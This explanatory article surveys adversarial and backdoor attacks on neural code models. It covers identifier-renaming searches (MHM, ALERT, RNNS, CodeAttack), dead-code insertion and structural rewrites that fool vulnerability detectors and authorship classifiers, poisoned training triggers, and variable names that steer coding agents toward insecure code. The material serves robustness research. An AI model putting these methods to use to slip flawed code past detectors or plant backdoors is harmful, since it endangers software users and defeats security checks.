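# Black-box and physical-world adversarial attacks on neural code models

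## What is an adversarial attack on a code model?

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input. It can be a small classifier with a single job or a large language model that writes software on request. An adversarial attack on a code model is a deliberate change to a program that makes the model's answer wrong without changing the program's behaviour. The change is called the perturbation, the changed program is an adversarial example, and the model under attack is the target model.

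Code models do several jobs, and attackers have different reasons to interfere with each. Function classification labels snippets by what they do, such as sorting a list or parsing a date. Clone detection decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing, which matters for finding plagiarism and copied bugs. Vulnerability detection labels code as flawed or sound, so a wrong answer can let a security hole through. Authorship attribution infers the programmer from the code's style, and a malware writer may want to stay hidden or pass for somebody else. Code search ranks snippets against a plain-language question. Summarisation briefly describes a function, and completion continues code a programmer has begun. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of 68 papers, divides such jobs into understanding tasks and generation tasks. The division matters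 for attacks because a classifier's label is either right or wrong, while a generated summary can be bad by degrees.

### The formal definition

Write f for the target model, x for the original program and y for its correct label. The attacker looks for a program x′ such that:

1. x′ is valid code in the same language;
2. x′ gives the same output as x on every valid input;
3. f(x) = y, but f(x′) ≠ y.

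*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines adversarial examples for code in this way. Condition 3 as written describes an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t in advance and needs f(x′) = t. The two goals are the same for a vulnerability detector with only two labels.

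Condition 2 is the hardest to meet because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike on every input. Researchers therefore rely on tests or on changes that should preserve behavior by construction. *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code* (2021) requires the transformed program to produce the same output for a given input. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) instead requires that the abstract syntax tree, which a parser builds from the program's text, keep its structure. This is easier to check, but it does not guarantee the same behavior, since a new name that clashes with an existing one can change what the program computes without changing the tree's shape.

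In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) do not claim that their modified programs are formally equivalent to the originals, because most benchmark programs are isolated snippets rather than complete projects. They applied static checks to all their tasks, but they could test behaviour by execution only on programs from Juliet, a suite of test cases with known flaws. Much of the published evidence therefore concerns programs that very probably behave like the originals, which falls slightly short of the definition.

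Generation tasks need another version of condition 3. Duan and colleagues compare each generated summary with a reference summary using BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of up to four words the two share. They count an attack as successful if it lowers the score from above zero to zero. A summary that makes the same point in other words can also score zero, so this criterion will count some harmless rewordings as successful attacks. In code search, the attacker targets a snippet's rank. *Vulnerable Code Search* describes an attacker who wants a chosen snippet, perhaps a malicious one, to appear among the top k results for a given question.

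### Why code differs from images

Research on adversarial examples for neural networks began largely with images. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can change the brightness of every pixel by an amount too small to see, using the gradient of the model's error to choose the direction of each change. Source code consists of discrete symbols, so an attacker can replace the name `count` with `total` but can't move it slightly in that direction. The altered code must also parse, which a single missing bracket can prevent. It must also behave as it did before, whereas an altered image only has to look the same to a person.

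Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* that every change to code is visible, so the usual mathematical limits on the size of image noise have no direct counterpart for code. They instead limited their attacks to one renamed variable or one added declaration per program. Even small changes allow too many variants to try them all. A function with five names and 10,000 possible replacements for each has about 10²⁰ renamed versions. Attack methods differ largely in how they choose which variants to try.

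Code does make the attacker's job easier in some ways. Renaming a variable once changes the text everywhere the variable appears, and the attacker can use a compiler to check immediately whether the result is still valid. An altered program also doesn't have to withstand changes in camera angle and lighting, as an altered road sign does, although the file may be processed in other ways before it reaches a model.

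### A worked example

The following Python function returns a sorted copy of a list. It compares neighbours and swaps them when they stand in the wrong order.

```python
def arrange(values):
    items = list(values)
    for i in range(len(items)):
        for j in range(len(items) - 1 - i):
            if items[j] > items[j + 1]:
                items[j], items[j + 1] = items[j + 1], items[j]
    return items
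```

An attacker renames the local variable `items` to `lines` in all ten places it occurs, then inserts a branch before the last line. The branch's condition can never be true because it requires a list to have a negative length.

```python
def arrange(values):
    lines = list(values)
    for i in range(len(lines)):
        for j in range(len(lines) - 1 - i):
            if lines[j] > lines[j + 1]:
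                lines[j], lines[j + 1] = lines[j + 1], lines[j]
    if len(lines) < 0:
        lines.clear()
    return lines
```

Both versions return [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2], and their outputs also match for every other valid list. This is because renaming a local variable doesn't change what Python code does, and the body of the new branch never runs. But if the attacker had renamed the parameter `values`, any caller that passes the argument by name would have failed, violating condition 2.

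Now suppose that a function classifier assigns a probability to each label. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

| Version | Output for [3, 1, 2] | "sort" | "filter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | [1, 2, 3] | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| After the renaming | [1, 2, 3] | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| After the renaming and the dead branch | [1, 2, 3] | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The renaming alone lowers the classifier's confidence but leaves its answer at "sort". Also adding the dead branch changes the answer to "filter". Such details can affect the prediction because a classifier learns from correlations in its training code, where a variable called `lines` may well appear more often in text filters than in sorting routines.

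Yefet and colleagues produced the same effect on a real model, code2vec, a small network of that period that predicts a method's name from its body. It originally named a Java sorting method "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. After they renamed one variable, it predicted a wrong name of their choice with a probability of 99.97%. When they instead added an unused declaration to the original method, it predicted a different name they had chosen with a probability of 100%. Across their experiments, targeted attacks succeeded up to 89% of the time and untargeted attacks up to 94%.

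Those figures come from older, small networks, but newer systems are still sensitive to names. *NameTrap* (2026) reports tests on six AI coding agents, which use a large language model to work on software. Variable names chosen to steer the agents toward security vulnerabilities succeeded in 31.1% of cases on average, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral names. Some of the effect therefore comes from losing the original names, but more of it comes from the choice of new ones.

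### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model, including its weights, and can compute which new name would push the answer furthest in the desired direction. Yefet and colleagues did this, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can too. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the white-box case more broadly and includes knowledge of the training data. An attacker may also have partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Pan and colleagues leave out this grey-box case because its boundaries are vague.

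A black-box attack does not use the target model's weights or gradients. The attacker can still send queries, each consisting of one input to the model and the answer it returns. With score access, the answer includes the model's probabilities. In the sorting example, the attacker sees the probability fall from 0.96 to 0.71, so they keep the renaming and build on it. With label-only access, the attacker sees "sort", then "sort" again, then "filter", and cannot tell after the first change that it helped. Duan and colleagues assume score access when they attack classifiers, and access only to the generated text when they attack summarisation models. They also assume that the attacker has the correct label or reference summary to guide the search, and for that reason they describe their work as controlled robustness testing.

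Some attackers never query the target model. They build the adversarial example on a surrogate model, which they control, and hope that it also misleads the target. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, the attacker has full access to one embedding model, a network that turns code into vectors for comparison, but the search service may run a different one. The attacker then has to get the altered code into the collection that the service indexes. NIST also describes attackers who first query the target model and train the surrogate on its answers.

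Commercial services that keep their weights private offer either score access or label-only access, and which one a customer gets can depend on the model and its settings. OpenAI's API reference lists an option that returns log probabilities for the output tokens, which are the words and word fragments of the answer. OpenAI also warns that parameter support can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

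In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a March 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user obtained log probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4. Requests for more than one candidate per token failed on all of these except GPT-5.1. Other models in the series returned the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". That fits *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, where a user dates the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 thread, a developer switched reasoning off and used the log probabilities to measure confidence in a class label, which is the kind of signal a score-access attack needs.

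On this evidence, OpenAI's customers get score access to some models when reasoning is off, and label-only access otherwise. The tests are informal and cover only the GPT-5 series. Duan and colleagues assume score access for small classifiers, but these tests suggest that an attacker cannot count on it with a large reasoning model.

### Kinds of perturbation and basic measures

Pan and colleagues sort perturbations into three kinds. Renaming changes an identifier, which is a name the programmer chose. Insertion adds dead code, which never runs or whose result the program never uses. Restructuring replaces a construct with an equivalent one, such as a `for` loop with a `while` loop or `a > b` with `b < a`. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) lists mostly the same changes from earlier research, along with reordering unrelated statements and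 deleting comments, and notes that researchers often combine these changes.

Restructuring needs the most care because it can change what a program does. One of the sixteen common rules that Pan and colleagues collect widens an integer type, for example from `int` to `long`, which changes the results of a Java program that relies on 32-bit overflow. Yefet and colleagues used only renaming and unused declarations because both are safe without a deeper analysis of the program, as long as a new name does not collide with an existing one.

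Most experiments report a few basic measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked programs for which the attack changes the model's output from correct to incorrect. The number of queries is how many inputs the attacker sends to the target model per program, usually reported as an average. The share of identifiers changed is the share of a program's identifiers that the attacker renames. In the sorting function, the attacker renamed one of the five identifiers (`arrange`, `values`, `items`, `i` and `j`), or 20%.

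An attack's success rate is measured only on programs the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model classifies 80 of 100 programs correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 40 of those, the rate is 50%. Duan and colleagues count this way, but studies differ in enough other respects that their rates are hard to compare. NIST describes reducing the number of queries as the main challenge for black-box attacks and says that successful recent methods, across machine learning in general, typically need fewer than 1,000.

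### Backdoors

The attacks described so far, which NIST calls evasion attacks, happen when the model is in use and leave it as its developer trained it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first tampers with the training, often by adding altered examples to the training data, so that the model learns to link a particular pattern, the trigger, with an output the attacker has chosen. The model then works normally until it receives code that contains the trigger. A backdoor attack therefore requires control over both the training data and later input, as NIST points out, while an evasion attack requires control over only the input.

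Evasion and backdoor attacks may use identical edits. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) lists renamed identifiers and branches with permanently false conditions among the usual backdoor triggers, and the sorting example contains one of each. An evasion attacker has to find a change that exploits what the model learned from ordinary code, and often has to search again for every program. A backdoor attacker chooses the change beforehand and teaches the model to respond to it, so the same trigger can work in many programs. Yang and colleagues say that, in practice, a backdoor attacker should expect to control less than 5% of the training data. Retraining on clean data would remove the backdoor, but it would leave the model open to evasion attacks.

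## How can an attacker mislead a model by renaming identifiers?

Pan and colleagues describe renaming as the most common attack on code models. The hard part is choosing the new names, and four methods published between 2020 and 2023 (MHM, ALERT, RNNS and CodeAttack) choose them differently.

### The shared loop

Renaming attacks mostly follow the same loop:

1. List the identifiers that can safely change, and rank them by how much they influence the model's answer.
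2. Propose new names for one of them, leaving out reserved words and names the program already uses.
3. Replace the old name everywhere it occurs and query the target model.
4. Keep or undo the change, depending on what happened to the probability of the correct label.
5. Stop when the model gives a wrong label, or when the names or the query budget run out.

In the worked example, the classifier labels the sorting function "sort" with a probability of 0.96. To rank the names, the attacker replaces each one in turn with a placeholder and queries the model again. If replacing `items` lowers the probability to 0.80, while replacing `values`, `i` or `j` barely changes it, the attacker starts by renaming `items`.

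If each of these four names has 60 candidate replacements, trying every combination would take 60⁴ queries, or about 13 million. A greedy search picks the best new name for one identifier before moving to the next, so it needs at most 240 queries plus a few for the ranking. However, it can miss a pair of new names that mislead the model only when used together.

### MHM

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, use random selection instead of ranking. Their method, the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), randomly picks one of the program's declared variables or functions and a new name from a set of candidates drawn from a fixed vocabulary. It then queries the model with the renamed program.

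MHM borrows its rule for keeping a change from Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a statistical method from the 1950s. The method draws samples from a chosen distribution by proposing random steps and accepting only some of them. Here f(x)[y] is the probability that the model gives to the correct label y for program x. MHM aims to visit each valid program with a probability proportional to 1 − f(x)[y], so that it spends more time on programs the model is unsure about. The general rule accepts a step from x to x′ with probability

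min(1, π(x′)Q(x | x′) / π(x)Q(x′ | x)),

where π is the chosen distribution and Q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x. MHM draws names with equal probability and any renaming can be reversed, so the two Q terms roughly cancel. That leaves

min(1, (1 − f(x′)[y]) / (1 − f(x)[y])).

Suppose the model's confidence in the correct label is 0.90. A new name that raises it to 0.95 gives 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5, so MHM accepts this unhelpful name half the time. A name that lowers the confidence to 0.80 gives 0.20 / 0.10 = 2, which the rule caps at 1, so MHM always accepts it.

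MHM accepts some bad steps because a name that doesn't help now may help after another name has changed. Its acceptance rule is strict when the model is nearly certain of the correct label and becomes looser as the attack progresses. A step that raises the model's confidence in that label from 0.99 to 0.999 has a 10% chance of acceptance, but a step that raises it from 0.50 to 0.55 has a 90% chance. MHM can therefore undo some of its progress when it is close to success.

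Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on function classification, using C and C++ solutions to 104 programming problems. They attacked an LSTM, which reads code as a sequence of tokens, and ASTNN, which reads the code's syntax tree. MHM succeeded on 71.3% of programs against the LSTM and 92.1% against ASTNN, although ASTNN was more accurate on unaltered code (98.2% compared with 92.9%).

GeneticAttack, an attack designed for ordinary text, changed the LSTM's answer for 92.5% of programs. But only 11.1% of its altered programs were valid code, compared with all of MHM's, so its success rate was 10.3%.

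### ALERT

MHM's random names can look out of place. In one example, it renamed a parameter called `buffer` to a long name unrelated to the function. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALERT, which is designed to choose names that fit the surrounding code. People in the paper's user study rated ALERT's results as more natural than MHM's.

ALERT gets its candidates from CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT, two models pre-trained on large amounts of code. Both can fill in a hidden piece of a program from its context. ALERT proceeds as follows:

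1. It splits a variable name into the pieces that the model uses, so `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`.
2. It hides each piece and collects the model's most likely replacements.
3. It combines the replacements into new names and converts each name into vectors that represent its meaning in context.
4. It keeps the names whose vectors are closest to those of the original, measured by cosine similarity, and discards invalid names.

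It repeats this for every place where the variable occurs and pools the results.

ALERT searches in two stages. It first ranks the variables by importance and renames them greedily in that order, each time choosing the candidate name that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. If that fails, it runs a genetic algorithm on a population of renaming plans, each of which maps old names to new ones. The algorithm favours the plans that mislead the model most, mixes parts of them and makes random changes, so it can find combinations that the greedy search missed.

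Yang and colleagues attacked CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT models fine-tuned for three tasks. They made MHM choose from ALERT's candidate names, so the comparison shows how well each method searches the same set.

| Task | CodeBERT, ALERT | CodeBERT, MHM | GraphCodeBERT, ALERT | GraphCodeBERT, MHM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 53.62% | 35.66% | 76.95% | 55.17% |
| Clone detection | 27.79% | 20.05% | 7.96% | 3.42% |
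| Authorship attribution | 35.78% | 19.27% | 61.47% | 32.11% |

ALERT did better in all six cases. But restricting MHM to these names took away one of its advantages, the ability to use any valid name in its vocabulary. When another team let each method use its own candidate names on 18 models, MHM had the higher success rate on ten.

### RNNS

In *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier attacks considered too few names because testing each one requires a query. ALERT, for example, considers about 60 per variable. Their method, RNNS, starts with a large collection of real variable names and uses the results of earlier queries to predict which names are worth testing.

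RNNS first ranks the variables. It replaces each variable's name with 16 fixed short names in turn, measures how much the model's probabilities vary, and puts the variables with the largest variation first.

It then uses a separate encoder to turn every name in the collection into a vector, so that similar names lie close together. If replacing one name with another lowered the model's confidence, RNNS looks a little further in the same direction. It calculates

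- the latest move, Δe = E(current name) − E(previous name);
- a running average of moves, Δs = (1 − α) × old Δs + α × Δe;
- the next search point, E(current name) + Δs.

E(name) is the name's vector, and α = 0.2 controls how much the latest move counts. If vectors had only two numbers, a first move from (1, 1) to (2, 1) would give Δe = (1, 0) and Δs = (0.2, 0), and the next search point would be (2.2, 1).

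RNNS tests the 60 names closest to that point, skipping any that differ too much from the original in meaning or length. It keeps a name only if it lowers the model's confidence to a new minimum, and it repeats this up to six times for each variable. This can take 360 queries per variable, plus the 16 for ranking. The prediction reduces the number of names to test, but RNNS must still query the model with every name it selects.

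Zhang and colleagues tested the three methods on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, each trained for six tasks in C, Java or Python. The tasks were vulnerability detection, clone detection, authorship attribution and three kinds of function classification. The averages below are across the resulting 18 models.

| Method | Average success rate | Lowest and highest | Average queries per program |
|---|---|---|---|
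| ALERT | 49.8% | 10.4% and 76.7% | 1,021 |
| MHM | 52.7% | 9.6% and 86.5% | 790 |
| RNNS | 68.2% | 39.6% and 89.5% | 734 |

RNNS had the highest success rate on all 18 models but needed the fewest queries on only eight. Query counts also depend on how easily a model is fooled, because an attack stops once it succeeds. RNNS had both its highest success rate and its lowest query count, 344, against CodeT5 on vulnerability detection.

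Successful RNNS attacks also replaced fewer variables, an average of 3.5 to 3.7 depending on the model, compared with more than five for MHM and ALERT. Removing RNNS's limits on meaning and length raised its success rate on every model. For authorship attribution with CodeBERT, the rate rose from 73.39% to 91.74%, with fewer than half the queries.

### CodeAttack

The first three methods attack classifiers. *CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2023) attacks models that translate code into another language, repair bugs or write summaries. These models output a sequence of tokens, so a single label's probability can't guide the search.

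CodeAttack hides one input token at a time and adds up how much the model's scores for the correct output tokens fall. It first attacks the input tokens that cause the largest total drop when hidden. CodeBERT generates up to 50 replacements for each one, and CodeAttack tries them until the output quality drops by a set amount, while keeping the altered code similar to the original.

| Task | Target models | Success rate | Queries per program |
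|---|---|---|---|
| Translation between C# and Java | CodeT5, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT | 89.3% to 98.0% | 21 to 37 |
| Repair of Java code | CodeT5, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT | 99.4% to 99.5% | 25 to 31 |
| Summaries of PHP code | CodeT5, CodeBERT, RoBERTa | 82.8% to 88.3% | 183 to 315 |

These rates are not comparable with the far worse rates of the other methods, because CodeAttack's edits can change what a program does or break it. CodeAttack can replace identifiers, keywords and values such as numbers and strings, and it can insert, delete or replace an operator. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign usually changes what a program computes, and deleting a bracket usually stops it from running. The published algorithm also replaces a token in one position at a time, so if that token is a variable, the rest of the program may keep using the old name, which breaks the code.

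Jha and Reddy compare such changes to typing errors and do not claim that the altered programs run as before. They asked three people to check the syntax of a sample of the altered snippets, because the code in their datasets could not be compiled. On average, the reviewers judged 60% of the Java snippets, 70% of the C# and 76% of the Python to be syntactically correct. Even a syntactically correct snippet may behave differently from the original, so many of CodeAttack's results fall outside the definition of an adversarial example.

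CodeAttack's success rates are hard to interpret. For translation and repair, it compares the model's output with a reference using CodeBLEU, a version of the BLEU score for code. If the attack changes what a program does, a faithful translation of the altered program will differ from the reference and score lower, even though the model made no mistake. A harmless new name can have the same effect if the model copies it into the translation. The success rate also depends on how large a drop in score counts as a success. CodeAttack succeeded on 99.36% of the repair examples for CodeT5, but the average CodeBLEU score fell only from 61.13 to 53.21.

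CodeAttack shows that influential tokens are better targets than random ones. When Jha and Reddy chose tokens at random, the attack did less damage and needed more queries. But we can infer little about renaming alone from CodeAttack's success rates.

### How the methods compare on equal terms

Each of these papers tested a complete attack, so a good result could come from the candidate names or from the search method. In March 2025, Wen, Hu and colleagues separated these two factors in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*. They ran seven search methods on the same candidate names, restricted all of them to renaming variables, and added a random baseline. They attacked CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on vulnerability detection, clone detection, authorship attribution and function classification.

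Every search in the following table except the random one uses the same kind of candidates as ALERT. Beam search is a greedy search that keeps the two best versions of the program at each step instead of one. PWVS is a greedy search that measures a variable's effect again after each replacement.

| Search method | Average success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 49.28% | 155,205 |
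| PWVS | 46.13% | 31,404 |
| Beam search | 46.10% | 43,919 |
| CodeAttack's search | 46.03% | 134,595 |
| RNNS's search | 45.76% | 26,303 |
| Greedy search | 45.14% | 24,916 |
| MHM's search | 38.00% | 177,469 |
| Random names | 26.19% | 824 |

Most of the searches did about equally well. The genetic algorithm had the highest average success rate, four percentage points above a plain greedy search, but it used about six times as many queries. Choosing names at random succeeded more than half as often as the genetic algorithm, with less than 1% of the queries. An attacker who has to pay for each query, or who could be blocked for sending too many, might prefer the random search.

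RNNS lost most of its lead when every method chose from the same collection of names, which suggests that its earlier success depended heavily on having a larger collection. The test is not conclusive, because Wen and colleagues describe their version of RNNS as its ranking followed by a greedy search and don't mention the step that predicts where to search next.

The choice of candidate names made a clearer difference. ALERT compares a new name with the old one, but Wen and colleagues also tried comparing the whole program before and after the renaming, keeping the names that changed its overall vector least. This raised the greedy search's average success rate from 45.14% to 50.98%. With the same search, random strings did slightly better than ALERT's names, at 45.68%, though people spot such strings easily.

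The order in which an attack renames variables had little effect on its success rate. With beam search, the best ranking method beat a random order by at most about two percentage points. A simple ranking saved some queries, but recalculating the ranking after every change could more than triple the number of queries.

Different searches also succeed on different programs, so combining two of them helps. ALERT's greedy search and genetic algorithm together averaged 47.78% with ALERT's own kind of names. Replacing the greedy stage with RNNS raised this to 56.17%, and adding the names chosen by whole-program similarity raised it to 61.41%. MHM did poorly alone but often succeeded where other methods failed, perhaps because its random steps reach combinations that greedy searches skip.

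Reported query counts for MHM differ widely. Wen and colleagues report 177,469 queries, whereas Zhang, Ma and colleagues report an average of 790. MHM as first published makes one query per iteration, and Wen and colleagues set a limit of 100 iterations, so their program must either work differently or count queries differently. Query counts are useful for comparing methods within one study, but they do not show how many queries a real attack would need.

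### Why names affect the answer

Jha and Reddy draw on earlier work that describes code as having two channels. The formal channel specifies what the machine does, and the natural channel uses names and comments to explain the code to people. They argue that models such as CodeBERT rely mainly on the natural channel, and they cite evidence that CodeBERT pays particular attention to keywords and identifiers. Renaming a variable from `total` to `x` changes the natural channel without changing the formal one.

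Relying on names is reasonable for ordinary code, because programmers tend to choose names that describe what the code does. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe the problem by distinguishing useful features from robust ones. Suppose the label y is +1 for sorting functions and −1 for everything else, and a feature g(x) is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if the average of y × g(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each program.

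Let the label y be +1 if a program x is a sorting function and −1 if it is not, and let the feature g(x) be +1 if the program has a variable named `swap` and −1 if it does not. If g(x) matches y 80% of the time, the average of y·g(x) is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the feature is useful. But an attacker can rename `swap` in every sorting function and give that name to a variable in every other program. The feature is then wrong every time, and the average falls to −1. Renaming would not change a feature based on how the program compares and moves values.

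Training can make a model more or less dependent on names. CodeT5 was trained partly to recover hidden identifiers, and Jha and Reddy suggest that this is why it resisted CodeAttack better than the other models. But in the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, CodeT5 was the easiest of the three models to fool. Random names alone fooled it 41.81% of the time, compared with 16.03% for CodeBERT and 20.73% for GraphCodeBERT. The two studies used different tasks and different changes, so the effect of this training remains unclear.

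Some models may also be easy to fool because they were never very good at the task. The vulnerability detectors that Zhang, Ma and colleagues attacked chose the correct one of two labels only 64% to 67% of the time. A model that has learned so little about what makes code vulnerable may change its answer after only a small change to the input. RNNS's success rates of 69% to 89% on these models are therefore partly due to the weakness of the detectors.

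### Where renaming fails

Pan and colleagues point out that renaming has little effect on a model that relies little on names. A model that receives every variable as a numbered placeholder gives the same answer whatever names the attacker chooses. Attackers can instead change the program's structure, or combine such changes with renaming.

Clone detection was the hardest task to attack in the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, where even the best combination of searches had an average success rate of only 20.65%. They conclude that attackers will need more than renaming to change how similar two pieces of code appear. But RNNS had a success rate of 41.28% against GraphCodeBERT, compared with about 10% for ALERT and MHM. Some of the apparent resistance therefore came from the limited choice of names in the earlier attacks.

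A targeted attack is also much harder when there are many labels. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues used RNNS to try to make CodeBERT attribute programs to a particular author out of 66, the attack succeeded only 6.4% of the time, compared with 73.39% when any wrong author counted as a success.

There is less evidence on large language models. Wen and colleagues tested ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They sent it authorship examples that had already fooled smaller models, rather than running their searches against it, and used only ten examples for each attack method and source model. These misled it between 7% and 42% of the time on average, depending on the method. The *NameTrap* tests covered newer coding agents, but neither study shows how well a search like MHM or RNNS would work if it could query a current large language model directly.

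All four methods guide their search with the model's probabilities or similar scores, which label-only access doesn't provide. With only labels, RNNS measures no variation when it ranks the variables, and its search point doesn't move until the label changes. If the attacker treats a correct label as a confidence of 1, MHM's rule divides zero by zero.

An attacker with label-only access can try random names until the predicted label changes. As a rough guide, the random baseline had an average success rate of 26.19%, but only 2.61% for clone detection with CodeBERT. The attacker can instead run the search on a surrogate model.

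## What do changes to program structure add?

When renaming fails, an attacker can add, rewrite or reorder statements. These changes give the attacker many more variants to try, but they can break the program in ways that careful renaming cannot.

### When a structural change is safe

These lines of C show the main structural changes and the condition under which each preserves the program's behaviour.

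| Change | Before | After | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-code insertion | `total += x;` | `int seen = total; total += x;` | The new code never runs, or it runs without affecting anything else |
| Swapping loops | `for (i = 0; i < n; i++) { f(i); }` | `i = 0; while (i < n) { f(i); i++; }` | The loop body contains no `continue` |
| Swapping conditions | `if (a > b)` | `if (b < a)` | The order in which the program evaluates `a` and `b` makes no difference |
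| Reordering | `w = 3; h = 4;` | `h = 4; w = 3;` | Neither statement changes anything that the other reads or changes |

Code that never runs can contain almost anything that compiles. Inserted code that does run must not change existing values, produce output, leave the function or cause an error. Errors are easy to overlook. In Java, `int first = items[0];` changes no existing variable but throws an exception if the array `items` is empty.

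The loop swap fails with `continue` because that statement jumps to the end of the loop body. A `for` loop still increases its counter after the jump, but the `while` version skips `i++` and may never stop. Other rewrites can also change what a program does. C lets one case of a `switch` run on into the next, so an attacker can replace the `switch` with a chain of `if` and `else if` only if no case does this. Swapping the sides of a comparison is harmless for plain variables, but not if each side is a function call that reads the next line of a file.

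For reordering, let R(s) be the set of values that statement s reads and W(s) the set that it changes. Two neighbouring statements s and t can trade places if neither can stop the program or leave the function, and if these three sets are empty:

- W(s) ∩ R(t)
- R(s) ∩ W(t)
- W(s) ∩ W(t)

Two print statements cannot be swapped even if they share no variables, because the swap changes the order of the output. In C, `*p = 1;` and `*q = 2;` conflict if `p` and `q` point to the same memory, even though the variable names differ.

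Duan and colleagues check such conditions automatically but approximately. For dead code, they look for function calls, jumps and assignments to existing names. A check like that would accept the faulty Java line above. For reordering, they look for apparent dependencies between statements, which may miss a dependency when two pointers refer to the same memory.

### Disguising an author with tree search

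Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, describe their method as the first black-box attack on authorship attribution. They wrote 36 automatic transformations for C++. Some replace `for` with `while` or move a block into a new function. Others change data types or replace one library call with another, such as `cout` with `printf`. Four insert or change patterns that mark an author's style, such as favourite variable names and type definitions.

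The attack has score access and uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. Each node of the tree is a version of the program, and each branch is a transformation. The search repeats four steps:

1. Selection: it moves down the tree to a version it has not yet explored, favouring branches that have scored well or that it has rarely visited.
2. Simulation: it builds several sequences of up to five transformations from that version and queries the model with each result.
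3. Expansion: it adds the new versions to the tree.
4. Backpropagation: it passes the scores back up the tree, so that each version has a record of the scores found below it.

After a fixed number of rounds, the attack commits to the transformation whose branch has the best average score. It then builds a new tree from there. It stops when it succeeds, reaches a limit or makes no progress for several rounds.

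Looking several steps ahead is useful because a single transformation may not change the score. Suppose the model gives author B a score of 0.10, and neither a new loop nor a new print command changes this, but the two together raise it to 0.40. A greedy search that tests one change at a time would keep neither. The tree search can find the pair because it tests whole sequences.

Quiring and colleagues attacked two attribution models, an LSTM and a random forest, which is not a neural network. Their data were 1,632 programs by 204 programmers, who had all solved the same eight problems in a programming contest. Before the attack, the random forest identified the right author 90.4% of the time and the LSTM 88.4%.

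| Attack | Random forest | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Targeted, with two sample files by the target author | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Targeted, without sample files | 71.2% | 69.1% |

The targeted tests covered every pairing of 20 programmers. The success rates were far higher than the 6.4% that RNNS achieved in its targeted authorship attack. But the models, programs and numbers of authors were different, so structural changes may explain only part of the gap.

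Most successful untargeted attacks added, removed or changed fewer than five lines, in files that averaged 74 lines. Against the random forest, these edits usually altered about half of the features the model used, because one edit affects many related measurements of style.

Quiring and colleagues also attacked the random forest without querying it, using a surrogate model they had trained on other programs by the same authors. This targeted attack succeeded 52% of the time.

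Names still mattered. The four transformations based on an author's habits made up 38% of those used in targeted attacks on the random forest and 48% of those used against the LSTM. Changes to control flow made up less than 10% in both cases.

All the altered programs gave the same output as the originals on the contest's test inputs, but this doesn't prove that they always would. One transformation replaces a C++ string, which can grow, with an array of fixed size. An input longer than the array would break the altered program but not the original. Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions are not strictly equivalent.

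### Choosing which dead code to insert

Tree search needs the model's scores. DIP (Na, Choi and Lee, 2023) is an alternative when the attacker can see only the model's predicted labels. A survey by Yang and colleagues lists DIP separately from the attacks that need scores.

DIP gets its guidance from CodeBERT, which the attacker can run privately, instead of from the target model. Chen and colleagues describe the main steps. DIP uses CodeBERT to find the places where the program seems most sensitive to an insertion. It then collects snippets from other programs, picks the statement that disturbs the original least, and wraps it in an unused variable. The result might look like this:

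```c
char *note = "return cache[key];";
```

The compiler treats the text in quotation marks as data that the program never uses, but a code model still reads it. The attacker therefore adds words from an unrelated program to the model's input without running that program's code.

The wrapping still has to suit the language. *HogVul* (2026), which compares a newer attack with DIP, illustrates DIP with a C function that has an added variable of type `string`. C has no built-in `string` type, so the altered function would not compile unless the program defined one.

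GraphCodeAttack uses the target model's predictions to choose which dead code to insert. Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, argue that fixed insertions such as `if (false)` cover too little of the variety in real code. Their attack queries the model with a collection of programs and records its predictions. It then parses the programs into syntax trees and looks for small patterns that are common in programs with one predicted label and rare in those with the other.

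For a set of patterns P, the attack maximises

q = −Σ (A₀ × A₁ + B₀ × B₁),

where the sum runs over the patterns. A₀ and A₁ are the numbers of programs in classes 0 and 1 that lack the pattern, and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers that contain it. The expression counts the pairs of programs from different classes that the pattern fails to tell apart.

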